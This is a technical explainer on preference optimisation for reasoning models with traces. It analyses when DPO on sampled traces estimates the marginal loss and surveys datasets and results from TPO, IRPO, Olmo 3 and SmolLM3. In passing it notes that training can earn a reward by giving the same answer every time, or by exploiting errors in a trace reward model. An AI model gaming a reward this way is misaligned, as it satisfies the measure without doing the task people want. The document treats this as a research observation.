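$$\frac{\pi^*(r,y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r,y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} = \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

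At this optimum, the joint log-ratio for any trace and answer equals the marginal log-ratio of the answer, so one trace is enough to find the marginal log-ratio.

The trained policy in the example is not such an optimum. The table below compares it with two other policies that also give the preferred answer 62% of the time. One changes only the answers after each trace, and changes them as little as possible. The other keeps the reference's posterior.

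| Policy | Probability of A | Preferred answer after A | Preferred answer after B | KL over answers | KL over whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes only the choice of trace | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| Changes only the answers | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Keeps the posterior over traces | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

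The policy in the last row multiplies the reference's joint probability of a trace and an answer by 1.24 if the answer is the preferred one and by 0.76 if it is the rejected one. For example, the probability of trace A with the preferred answer rises from 0.40 to about 0.50. The policy still picks A more often than the reference does, because A leads to the preferred answer more often. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) derives a general rule of this kind for responses made of a style and a solution, where only the solution earns a reward. The best policy reweights each style by the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the solutions that the reference would write in that style.

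The result carries over to DPO. If raters judge only answers, the Bradley–Terry model also holds for whole outputs, with a reward that does not depend on the trace. DPO with joint probabilities therefore fits a correct model of the raters, and with unlimited data its loss is lowest at the best policy under the whole-output penalty. That policy also minimises the marginal loss, because it has the right answer probabilities. *EXACT* (2026) proves that an objective with a KL penalty has only one best policy. For whole outputs, this fixes the probabilities of traces as well as answers, whereas every policy with the right answer probabilities minimises the marginal loss. All three trained policies in the table minimise the marginal loss if $\beta = 1$ and raters choose the preferred answer 62% of the time.

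The claim that the two DPO losses share an optimum is an inference from their formulas, and none of these papers states it. It holds only if the data cover every trace the reference model could generate, the trained model is flexible enough to represent the optimal policy, and the raters disagree in the way Bradley–Terry assumes. If the raters always chose the same answer, a larger margin would always lower both losses, so neither would have an optimum.

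Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss with joint probabilities has the same optimum as the marginal loss, which narrows the case against DPO on sampled traces. Zhu and colleagues suggest a different optimum when they describe the marginal loss as ideal and the joint loss as a practical approximation. But a real dataset contains one trace for each answer, out of perhaps $10^{30}$ plausible ones, and training stops long before it reaches the optimum. Their main complaint, that sampled traces make the gradient noisy, applies under these conditions.

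Training with a whole-output penalty may also fail to find the balanced change in the last row of the table. GRPO sums the penalty over tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that changing the reasoning is therefore penalized at many tokens and changing only the answer at a few, so training tends to change the answer. The argument is about models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers, which can earn the reward by giving the same answer every time. A preference reward is harder to satisfy that way, but the difference in penalty would remain.

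### What the marginal loss leaves open

The marginal loss depends on the traces only through the total probability of each answer. The loss would be the same whether a model reached the short wine answer through a careful comparison of stain removers, two thousand tokens of repetition, or wrong reasoning that happened to produce a good answer.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which increases the total probability of correct outputs without constraining how that probability is spread among them. The paper argues that, in practice, GRPO concentrates it on a few dominant solutions. So a distribution that the objective does not constrain may still change a great deal during training, for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. *ThoughtFold* (2026) describes one such side effect, in which GRPO also reinforces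 redundant steps because it gives every token in a trace the same credit when the answer is correct.

A penalty on whole outputs constrains the traces only by preserving how often the reference produces each trace before a given answer. If 90% of the reference's short wine answers came after a repetitive trace, 90% of the best policy's would too. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) considers a reward for success with a penalty on whole outputs, and finds that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference restricted to its successful outputs. The successful traces keep their relative frequencies throughout. This should suit a developer who wants to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, as DeepSeek-AI did, but one who wants shorter or clearer traces will have to ask for them separately, because comparisons of answers don't show which of two traces is better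 when both lead to the same answer.

### When the preference concerns the trace

Sometimes people care about the trace. DeepSeek-AI's harmlessness score covered the entire response, so a response with a safe answer could score badly if its trace contained dangerous instructions. Some users ask a model to reason in a certain language. Even a user who never reads the trace may prefer a short one because the answer arrives sooner.

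The reward in these cases is $R(x,r,y)$, and Bradley–Terry applies to whole outputs. *From r to Q* (2024) derives the matching form of DPO, which sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in an output. For a trace and its answer, this total is the joint log-ratio. Computing it takes one pass through each model and requires no sum over other traces, because the rater judged this one. The marginal loss would be wrong here because it would apply the rater's judgment of one trace to every trace that leads to the same answer.

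Developers can also collect such preferences deliberately. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) trains a reward model on pairs of traces that both lead to a correct answer, so that correctness cannot explain why one is better. Adding the reward model's scores to reinforcement learning improved results by up to 3.9%. *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) starts from DPO pairs that contrast a correct outcome with an incorrect one. It argues that these pairs do not reflect whether the reasoning is reliable, so it adds pairs in which one chain of reasoning has a clearly higher estimated score for its intermediate steps.

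The choice of penalty matters much more when a developer scores both the answer and the trace than when they score only the answer. Suppose the total reward is the sum of the two scores. With a penalty on whole outputs, the best policy shifts towards high-scoring traces but is penalized for moving away from the reference. With a penalty on answers alone, changes to the traces are not penalized, so the best policy writes only the highest-scoring trace, however strange it is. This is again an inference from the formulas, and none of these papers states it. A reward model for traces will have errors like any other, and a penalty on answers alone would do nothing to stop training from exploiting them.

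## What DPO computes from a single sampled trace

When raters have compared only answers, a developer who wants to use DPO usually takes the trace that the model happened to write before each answer and scores the two together, as Zhu and colleagues did. With $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the traces before the preferred and rejected answers, the single-trace loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \hat m)\big], \qquad \hat m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^+, y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^-, y^- \mid x)}$$

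This is the ordinary DPO loss with the trace counted as part of the output. Computing each of the four probabilities takes one pass through a model, and the loss no longer contains a sum over traces.

### One update on one pair

The log of a joint probability is a sum with one term for every token of the trace and every token of the answer. The prompt's tokens contribute no terms, because both models take the prompt as given. The gradient for one pair is therefore the DPO gradient with the trace written out:

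$$\nabla_\theta \ell_t = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \hat m)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^+ \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, r^+) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^- \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, r^-)\Big]$$

In the wine example, suppose the short answer has 60 tokens and the eleven-step list has 200. Zhu and colleagues measured an average log-probability of −0.453 per trace token and −0.261 per answer token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At those rates, the 900-token trace has a log-probability of about −408, and the short answer that follows it has about −16. The 2,400-token trace has about −1,087, and the list that follows it has about −52. In both cases, the trace accounts for more than 95% of the total.

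These large numbers cancel at the first update because the policy still equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the weight $\sigma(-\beta \hat m)$ is 0.5 for every pair. The imbalance returns as soon as the policy moves. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred output by 0.01 and lowers that of every token in the rejected output by the same amount. The preferred trace then adds 9 to the margin and its answer adds 0.6, while the rejected trace adds 24 and its answer adds 2. The traces contribute 33 of the total margin of 35.6.

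With the default $\beta$ of 0.1, this margin reduces the weight to 0.03, so the pair contributes almost nothing to training. The answers alone would have given a margin of 2.6 and a weight of 0.44. Zhu and colleagues searched over settings and used $\beta = 0.01$ for DPO, which gives a weight of 0.41 in this example. A smaller $\beta$ compensates for long outputs in general, but pairs with very long traces still reach a low weight sooner than pairs with short ones.

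Every token in an output has the same coefficient in the gradient. The update raises the log-probability of the whole preferred trace and lowers that of the whole rejected one, including any correct and useful sentences in it. If the long rejected trace contains a correct warning that hot water shrinks wool, the update makes that warning less likely too, because the rater disliked an eleven-step list. Nothing in the data or the loss distinguishes the warning from the repetition around it.

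The useful signal comes from averaging over many pairs. If a warning about hot water appears equally often before preferred and rejected answers, DPO raises its probability about as often as it lowers it, and the changes roughly cancel. A pattern that appears more often before preferred answers gets a net increase in probability. This can work well with enough data, but each pair contributes thousands of changes in token probabilities that have little to do with the rater's choice.

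The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the margin can grow mainly through a fall in the rejected output's log-ratio. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) found that late in DPO training, the implied reward of the preferred responses stopped growing steadily, while that of the rejected ones fell drastically. A long rejected trace has many tokens whose probabilities can fall. The loss falls when that particular 2,400-token text becomes less likely, even if the model still writes the same list after a slightly different trace.

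### From the joint ratio to the marginal ratio

Zhu and colleagues describe the single-trace loss as a one-sample approximation of the marginal probabilities. A joint probability by itself is a very poor estimate of a marginal probability, because it is one term in a sum that may have $10^{30}$ plausible terms. The ratio of two joint probabilities is a much better estimate of the ratio of the corresponding marginals.

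Suppose that the reference model wrote the trace and the answer together. Given the answer $y$, its trace is then a draw from the reference's posterior, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x, y)$. Averaging the joint ratio over that posterior gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(r,y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r,y \mid x)}\right] = \sum_r \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r,y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(r,y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r,y \mid x)} = \frac{\sum_r \pi_\theta(r,y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

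The reference's joint probability cancels, and the sum that remains is the policy's marginal probability. The joint ratio from one trace is therefore an unbiased estimate of the marginal ratio. This is importance sampling, and it requires the reference to assign nonzero probability to every trace the policy might generate before that answer.

Sampling a trace from the posterior is impractical when the answer is fixed in advance. Here, the model wrote the trace first and then the answer, so the trace is already one draw from the posterior given that answer. A second trace for the same answer would again be very hard to get.

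Choosing which answers to compare does not distort the estimate if the choice depends only on the answers. Zhu and colleagues generated five responses per prompt, scored the final answers with a reward model, and kept the best and the worst. This makes good and bad answers more common in the dataset than in the model's ordinary output. But because the selection used only the answers, each trace is still a draw from the posterior over traces given its answer.

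DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average. Write $\hat\rho(r,y)$ for the joint log-ratio. It equals the marginal log-ratio $\rho(y)$ plus the log-ratio of the two posteriors, so its average over the reference's traces is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\hat\rho(r,y)\big] = \rho(y) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x,y)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(r \mid x,y)\big)$$

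The shortfall is the KL divergence from the reference's posterior over traces to the policy's. It is zero when both models reach the answer through the same traces with the same relative frequencies. Both log-ratios in a pair have such a shortfall, and the margin subtracts one from the other:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat m] = m - \mathrm{KL}^+ + \mathrm{KL}^-$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}^+$ and $\mathrm{KL}^-$ are the shortfalls for the preferred and rejected answers. If the two posteriors have shifted by similar amounts, most of the bias cancels. If the posterior has shifted more for the rejected answer, the sampled margin is too large on average, and training treats the pair as better learned than it is.

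The gradient has the same structure. Phan and colleagues showed that the gradient of an answer's marginal log-probability is the posterior average of the joint gradients, but the posterior in their formula is the current policy's. DPO averages over traces from the reference instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x,y)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r,y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x,y)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(r \mid x,y)\big)$$

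At the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5. The single-trace gradient is therefore an unbiased estimate of the marginal gradient, however long the traces are. In later updates, the KL term pulls the policy's posterior over traces back towards the reference's for preferred answers and pushes it away for rejected answers, which enter the loss with the opposite sign.

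The bias can grow because the dataset stays fixed while the policy changes. Phan and colleagues faced a related problem when they trained models on questions with known answers. They kept one trace per question in memory and replaced it whenever the current model generated a new trace that reached the correct answer. They expected little bias if these replacements kept up with changes in the model. Ordinary DPO does not replace its traces during a run. A developer can restore the unbiased starting point by periodically sampling new pairs from the current policy and making that policy the new reference.

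Whether the bias or the scatter is larger depends on how far the posterior has moved. If many small token-level changes make the joint log-ratio roughly normally distributed, the shortfall is half the log-ratio's variance. A shortfall of 0.02 then corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times as large. At a shortfall of 2 the two are equal, and beyond that the bias is larger. For a 2,400-token trace, a shortfall of 2 is less than 0.001 per token, so small changes in wording could produce it in long traces. These figures are for a single log-ratio, and part of the bias would still cancel in the margin.

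The DPO loss adds a further error because it is a curved function of the margin, so the average loss over noisy margins differs from the loss at the average margin. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed this effect for masked diffusion models, which are language models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Those models cannot compute the exact probability of a response either, so their developers estimate a lower bound on it from random maskings. When the estimate of $\beta$ times the margin is unbiased, the average error in the loss is at most the standard deviation of that estimate. Single-trace DPO meets that condition at the first update but not in general, so the shifted posterior generally adds a separate error.

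### Sampled margins in the two-trace model

The model with traces A and B shows how these errors compare. Training raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.7, and the true margin is then 0.49. The joint ratio is therefore 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B, whichever answer follows. The reference wrote A before 80% of its preferred answers and 20% of its rejected ones, so a sampled pair can have any of four combinations of traces.

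| Trace before preferred answer | Trace before rejected answer | Probability | Single-trace margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | ln 1.4 − ln 0.6 = +0.85 |
| A | A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0 |
| B | B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | ln 0.6 − ln 1.4 = −0.85 |

The average ratio for the preferred answer is 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.24, which equals the marginal ratio. The average log-ratio is 0.167, a shortfall of 0.048 from the true value of 0.215. For the rejected answer, the shortfall is 0.067. The average margin is therefore too high by the difference between the two shortfalls, at 0.51 instead of 0.49.

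No single pair gives a value close to 0.49. Each value is either 0.36 too high, 0.49 too low or, in one case out of 25, has the wrong sign for the direction of the change. The standard deviation is 0.48, about 25 times the bias. Zhu and colleagues trained with batches of 128 pairs. Averaging 128 independent pairs from this model would reduce the standard deviation to 0.04, still twice the bias. Averaging about 650 pairs would make the standard deviation equal to the bias.

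The curvature of the loss has little effect here. With $\beta = 1$, the loss averaged over sampled pairs is 0.498, compared with 0.471 at the average margin. This 0.027 difference is far below Zhu, Wang and colleagues' bound, which would be 0.48. The marginal loss is 0.478. With $\beta = 0.1$, the sampled and marginal losses differ by at most 0.001.

Training depends on the gradient, which we can also calculate by hand if the only trainable parameter is the log-odds of choosing trace A. The table shows how strongly the gradient pushes that parameter towards A, divided by $\beta$.

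| Policy | $\beta$ | Marginal loss | Single-trace loss, average | Single-trace loss, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | any | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| After training | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| After training | 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The averages agree at the first update, as the derivation requires, and differ afterwards. The single-trace push is too strong with $\beta = 0.1$, because the traces still occur at the reference model's frequencies, and too weak with $\beta = 1$. The weight falls most for pairs with a margin of +0.85, which push towards A, and rises for the rare pairs that push towards B. In all three rows, the standard deviation is much larger than the bias.

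A model with two traces shows that a loss can be nearly right on average and still give a poor estimate from each pair, but it can't show how large either error is in a real model.

### Pairs that break the identity

The argument requires traces from the reference's own posterior, and several common ways of building a dataset violate that.

The simplest violation is to take traces from another model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a preference dataset built from traces generated by Qwen3 32B, paired with deliberately worse responses. Suppose an outside model always reached the preferred answer through trace B. Every joint ratio for that answer would be 0.6, even though the policy had made the answer 24% more likely. The bias would also be present from the first update, because the preferred half of each pair would push the policy towards B, which usually leads the policy to the rejected answer.

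When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommended fine-tuning the reference on the preferred responses before starting DPO. This is a partial remedy that brings the reference closer to the model that wrote the data. It would not have appealed to Olmo 3's developers, who found that further imitation of the Qwen3 traces made their model worse. They wanted the model to learn from the contrast between better and worse outputs, and a dataset can support that without giving an unbiased estimate of any marginal ratio.

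Sampling settings cause a milder mismatch. Zhu and colleagues generated their responses at a temperature of 0.8, which favors likely tokens more than the model's own probabilities do. A token with a probability of 10%, against a single alternative at 90%, appears only about 6% of the time. *Thinking LLMs* used the same temperature and also restricted each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, so some traces that are possible under the policy can't appear at all. If the loss uses the model's unmodified probabilities, as DPO normally does, the traces are not quite draws from the posterior that the formula assumes. Phan and colleagues avoided this mismatch by sampling at a temperature of 1 unless they stated otherwise.

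Limits on length can do more damage. Zhu and colleagues set a maximum of 4,096 tokens per sequence in training, while some reasoning models write tens of thousands for one response. If a developer discards outputs over the limit, the remaining traces come from the posterior restricted to short ones, and the estimate omits the probability of reaching the answer through longer traces. If the developer truncates outputs at the limit, the answer is removed first because it comes at the end, and the loss then compares the openings of two traces. If the policy had changed only its answers and not its distribution over traces, every such margin would be zero.

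The identity also fails when developers select pairs by their traces. In the two-trace model, if a developer kept only pairs with trace A before the preferred answer and B before the rejected one, perhaps because A is shorter, every margin would be +0.85. The lack of scatter might look like an improvement, but the margin would overstate the change in the answers by 73%, however many pairs the developer collected. A filter that removes rambling or unfinished traces could unintentionally have a similar effect.

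Some developers deliberately select outputs by their traces. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) uses correct outputs with shorter traces as the preferred ones, so that a spoken assistant responds sooner. It also uses a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each output's log-probability by its number of tokens so that long traces don't dominate the margin through their length. But the normalised quantity is no longer the log of a probability ratio, so the identity would not apply even with traces from the right posterior.

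*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes pairs that differ mainly in their reasoning. Its developers sampled four outputs for each of 60,850 questions and found that their 8-billion-parameter model wrote no reasoning in 64.5% of the outputs, compared with 13.2% for a 30-billion-parameter model. After they used DPO to correct this, both models wrote reasoning. The preference concerns the trace itself, so the joint log-ratio is the quantity they need.

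### Measurements of the variation between traces

To show that sampled traces cause noise, Zhu and colleagues generated five responses to each question with the trace on and five with it off. They calculated the variances of log-probability and length within each set of five, then averaged them over questions. With the trace on, the log-probability covers both the trace and the answer. The last row of the table follows from their figures for token shares and log-probabilities.

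| Measure | 7B model | 1.5B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of log-probability, trace on ÷ trace off | 10.17 | 3.68 | 1.23 |
| Variance of length, trace on ÷ trace off | 2.91 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| Mean length, trace on ÷ trace off | 3.17 | 2.72 | 1.86 |
| Trace's share of tokens | 64% | 61% | 55% |
| Average log-probability per trace token | −0.453 | −0.679 | −0.484 |
| Average log-probability per answer token | −0.261 | −0.403 | −0.422 |
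| Trace's share of total log-probability | 75% | 73% | 58% |

In all three models, the traces are longer than the answers, and their average negative log-probability per token is 1.15 to 1.73 times as high. In the 7B and 1.5B models, answers written after a trace are also more predictable per token than answers written without one, probably because the trace already determines part of the content. Most of the total log-probability therefore comes from the trace, as Zhu and colleagues argue.

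With the trace on, the scatter, measured by standard deviation, is 3.2 times as large for the 7B model, 1.9 times for the 1.5B model and only 1.1 times for the 8B model. The evidence of extra noise is therefore weakest for the 8B model, which is the newest of the three starting models and by far the best on the chat benchmarks.

These are also variances of log-probabilities, whereas the claim that sampled traces destabilise training is about gradients, and high variance in one need not mean high variance in the other. At the first update, the two wine outputs have log-probabilities about 700 apart, but their margin is zero because the reference gives each output the same probability as the policy does. Zhu, Wang and colleagues describe this cancellation in diffusion models. When the policy and the reference score the same random sample and their estimates are positively correlated, the difference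 between the estimates varies less than it would with separate samples. Single-trace DPO always scores the same trace under both models.

The gradient can still vary when the margin does not. At the first update of the two-trace model, every margin is zero, but the push towards trace A averages 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Zhu, Wang and colleagues bound the gradient's variance with two terms, one for noise in the margin, which is zero at the start of training, and one for noise in the margin's gradient, which is not.

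There is still some reason to expect noisier gradients from longer and less predictable text. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities $p_i$. For a token sampled from the model, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the scores has an average squared length of $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. This is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens and about 0.02 when one token has a probability of 99%. A trace with many uncertain tokens therefore adds more variation than a short, predictable answer. How much of this variation reaches the parameter gradients depends on the rest of the network, so the ratios in the table can't be read as ratios of gradient variance.

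The five responses to each question also generally contain different answers, so their variance mixes differences between answers with differences between traces that lead to the same answer. For a given pair, only the second kind of difference makes the single-trace gradient scatter around the marginal one. Measuring that scatter would require gradients from several traces for the same answer, but Zhu and colleagues report only log-probabilities and lengths.

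## How preference pairs with traces are built, and what training on them achieved

A preference pair for a reasoning model contains two traces as well as two answers, and the developer has to decide what makes one response better than the other. Some developers have a judge compare only the answers, then attach the trace that came before each one. Others skip the judge and pair an output from a strong model with one from a weak model, assuming the strong model's is better. A few rank the traces themselves, usually by length. All of them train with DPO or a closely related method, but the model learns a different preference in each case.

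### Pairs judged by the answer alone

*Thinking LLMs* introduced Thought Preference Optimization (TPO) in 2024. The method starts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which normally answers directly, and prompts it to write its thoughts before its response. A generic prompt leaves the content of the thoughts open, while a more specific one asks for a draft response and an evaluation of that draft. Both prompts tell the model to mark where the final response begins, so that a program can separate it from the thoughts.

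The researchers ran up to four rounds of training, each with 5,000 new instructions. The model writes eight outputs for each instruction, and a judge scores the responses without seeing the thoughts. The outputs with the best and worst responses, including their thoughts, become a preference pair. The researchers train the model on these pairs with DPO for ten epochs (passes through the data) and keep the checkpoint that does best on 1,500 separate prompts. The next round starts from that checkpoint and discards the old pairs.

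They hid the thoughts from the judge partly because no available judge could evaluate them. They also wanted better responses, and thought it safer to score those directly than to score something that might not match response quality. Their main judge was ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that gives each response a numerical score. They also tried a 70-billion-parameter model that compares two responses at a time.

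Judges often favour long responses, and in one round of training without any correction the average response grew by about 15%. The researchers therefore subtracted a length penalty from the score:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - \bar{s}}{\text{sd}(s)} - \rho\,\frac{\ell - \bar{\ell}}{\text{sd}(\ell)}$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score and $\ell$ is the length of the response. The means (marked with bars) and standard deviations are taken over the eight outputs for the same instruction, which puts score and length on the same scale. The value of $\rho$ was between 0 and 0.5. The score and the penalty depend only on the response, so the thoughts still don't affect the selection. The one exception was that outputs in the wrong format were also used as rejected examples, in no more than about 10% of cases.

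To find out what the thoughts contributed, the researchers trained the same model without them, using the same judge, data and loss. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the runs that used ArmoRM and instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thoughts | 24.9% | 37.6% | 41.1% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
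| Generic thoughts | 17.3% | 32.8% | 43.0% | 47.0% | 50.2% |
| Thoughts with a draft | 16.4% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 52.5% | 50.8% |

Before training, prompting the model for generic thoughts lowered the win rate from 24.9% to 17.3%. The best model trained with thoughts reached 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for the best model trained without them. On Arena-Hard, the prompt without training lowered the score from 20.6% to 14.1%. Training with thoughts raised it to 37.3%, compared with 33.0% for training without them.

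Most of the improvement came from preference training itself, since the model without thoughts gained 23.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. Thinking added another 4.1 points when each method's best round is compared, but only 2.4 when both are compared after round four. A gap of that size in a single run could be due to chance, but the models with thoughts also finished ahead in the two other settings, by 4.2 points with the larger judge and by 3.0 points with ArmoRM and a different set of instructions, so the benefit is probably real.

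The method needed at least two rounds to overtake the model without thoughts. *Thinking LLMs* attributes the initial deficit to earlier training that had heavily optimised the starting model to answer directly. One round was probably not enough because DPO can only choose among outputs that the current model writes, and in round one all eight candidates come from a model that uses its thoughts poorly. The update makes the more useful kinds of thought more common, so the next round's samples include thoughts that the original model would rarely have written. Drawing new samples also limits the bias that builds up when the policy moves away from a fixed set of traces.

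Over four rounds, generic thoughts shrank by 61% and thoughts with a draft by 30%, although nobody scored the thoughts. They were short to begin with, at about 800 and 2,200 characters, which is probably a few hundred tokens. Noise from sampled traces should therefore be a much smaller problem here than for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens, so TPO's success does not show that the procedure works equally well on long traces.

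When GPT-4 compared the two trained models on 20 categories of instruction, thinking helped with marketing, health and translation as well as with mathematical and analytical requests. But training sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The original model solved 69.7% when told to give only a number, compared with 51.3% after training without thoughts, and the models with thoughts did worse still. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved mathematics, and the judge scored general quality rather than correctness. The three reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues trained with DPO showed no such loss on average.

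In September 2024, a score of 52.5% ranked third on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, behind two versions of GPT-4. It would not stand out now, since Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, scored 78.6% after its DPO stage, though that model is four times as large and the evaluation settings may differ. The comparison with and without thoughts is still useful because the thoughts were the only difference between the two runs.

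An earlier method, Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (IRPO; Pang et al., 2024), used known correct answers instead of a judge. The model writes several chains of reasoning for a problem. A chain that reaches the correct answer becomes the preferred output, and one that doesn't becomes the rejected output. IRPO also compares answers, since a chain that guesses the correct answer counts as much as one that reaches it by a valid argument.

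IRPO also adds a loss term that directly raises the log-probability of the preferred output, which can fall under DPO alone. Developers use the same term in imitation training. *Thinking LLMs* found that adding it made almost no difference after one round, with a win rate of 31.6% against 32.0% for plain DPO. Most developers have since moved to reinforcement learning for problems with checkable answers.

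### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

A developer can also build preference pairs without a judge, by preferring a larger model's responses to a smaller model's. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, describe an experiment with Tülu 3 8B, an ordinary model that solved 76.0% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Two smaller Llama models, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, wrote responses to the same prompts. Fine-tuning Tülu on the 3-billion model's responses lowered its score to 70.3%, and fine-tuning it on the 1-billion model's responses lowered it to 46.4%. But DPO, with the 3-billion model's responses preferred to the 1-billion model's, raised the score to 81.5%.

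The proposed explanation, called the delta learning hypothesis, is that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of the better one. A model trained to imitate responses also learns their mistakes. In DPO, what the two responses share roughly cancels out, so the model learns mainly from how they differ. If the stronger small model checks its arithmetic more often than the weaker one, a larger model trained on their responses can learn to check even more often.

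#### Olmo 3 Think

The developers of Olmo 3 Think applied the same idea to a model that writes traces. They had already trained it to imitate about 2.3 million examples, many with traces by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1. For the DPO stage, they built 200,000 pairs without having a judge compare the outputs. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred output and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, both with thinking switched on. *Olmo 3* explains that the usual judged datasets draw on many models, and few models have available traces.

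About a third of the prompts came from chat and instruction-following datasets, and another sixth from UltraFeedback. Mathematics made up about 10%, code 12% and science 11%. The developers removed preferred outputs that were off-topic or named the wrong model as their author. They left the rejected outputs unfiltered because errors in them could provide useful contrast. Experiments with long traces took a lot of compute, so they compared mixtures of prompts using outputs without traces and then generated traces for the best three. Training lasted one epoch. They tuned the number of pairs because too much preference training made results worse.

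The report gives scores immediately before and after this stage, so its effect can be separated from that of the reinforcement learning that followed.

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after DPO | 32B before | 32B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
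| GPQA (science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 55.7 | 57.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Average of all 17 benchmarks | 62.2 | 64.3 | 69.7 | 71.7 |

The average rose by about two points at both sizes, with the largest gains in code and chat. Some of the smaller changes may be noise. When *Olmo 3* repeated its evaluations, GPQA scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the 32B model's gain of 1.9 points is weak evidence of improvement. LiveCodeBench scores varied by only about 0.3 points, so the gains of six to seven points on that benchmark are probably not noise.

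Both models became worse at following instructions. The preferred outputs cannot easily explain this, because Qwen3 32B, which wrote them, scores 86.5 on IFEval, higher than either Olmo model did before DPO. Training on the difference between the Qwen models evidently improved the student's reasoning and made its chat answers more appealing, but did not teach it to follow instructions such as word limits. The next stage included rewards for following checkable instructions and raised the IFEval scores to 88.2 and 89.0. The developers also report that reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly after imitation.

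A higher score after DPO could come from better traces or from better answers after the same traces. Running each version with an empty trace as well could help distinguish the two. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) does this with the three Olmo 3 Think 7B checkpoints to study how varied their outputs are, but all the scores in the table were measured with traces enabled.

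#### SmolLM3

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a trace. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), its preference stage used an existing dataset for answers without traces, and outputs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B for answers with them. In place of DPO it used Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which the developers found more stable and which gave better results in their own tests. The variant called APO-zero has the loss

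$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\sigma(\beta\hat\rho^{+}) + \sigma(\beta\hat\rho^{-})\big]$$

where $\hat\rho^{+}$ and $\hat\rho^{-}$ are the joint log-ratios of the preferred and rejected outputs. Unlike DPO, APO-zero always rewards a rise in the preferred output's log-ratio and a fall in the rejected output's.

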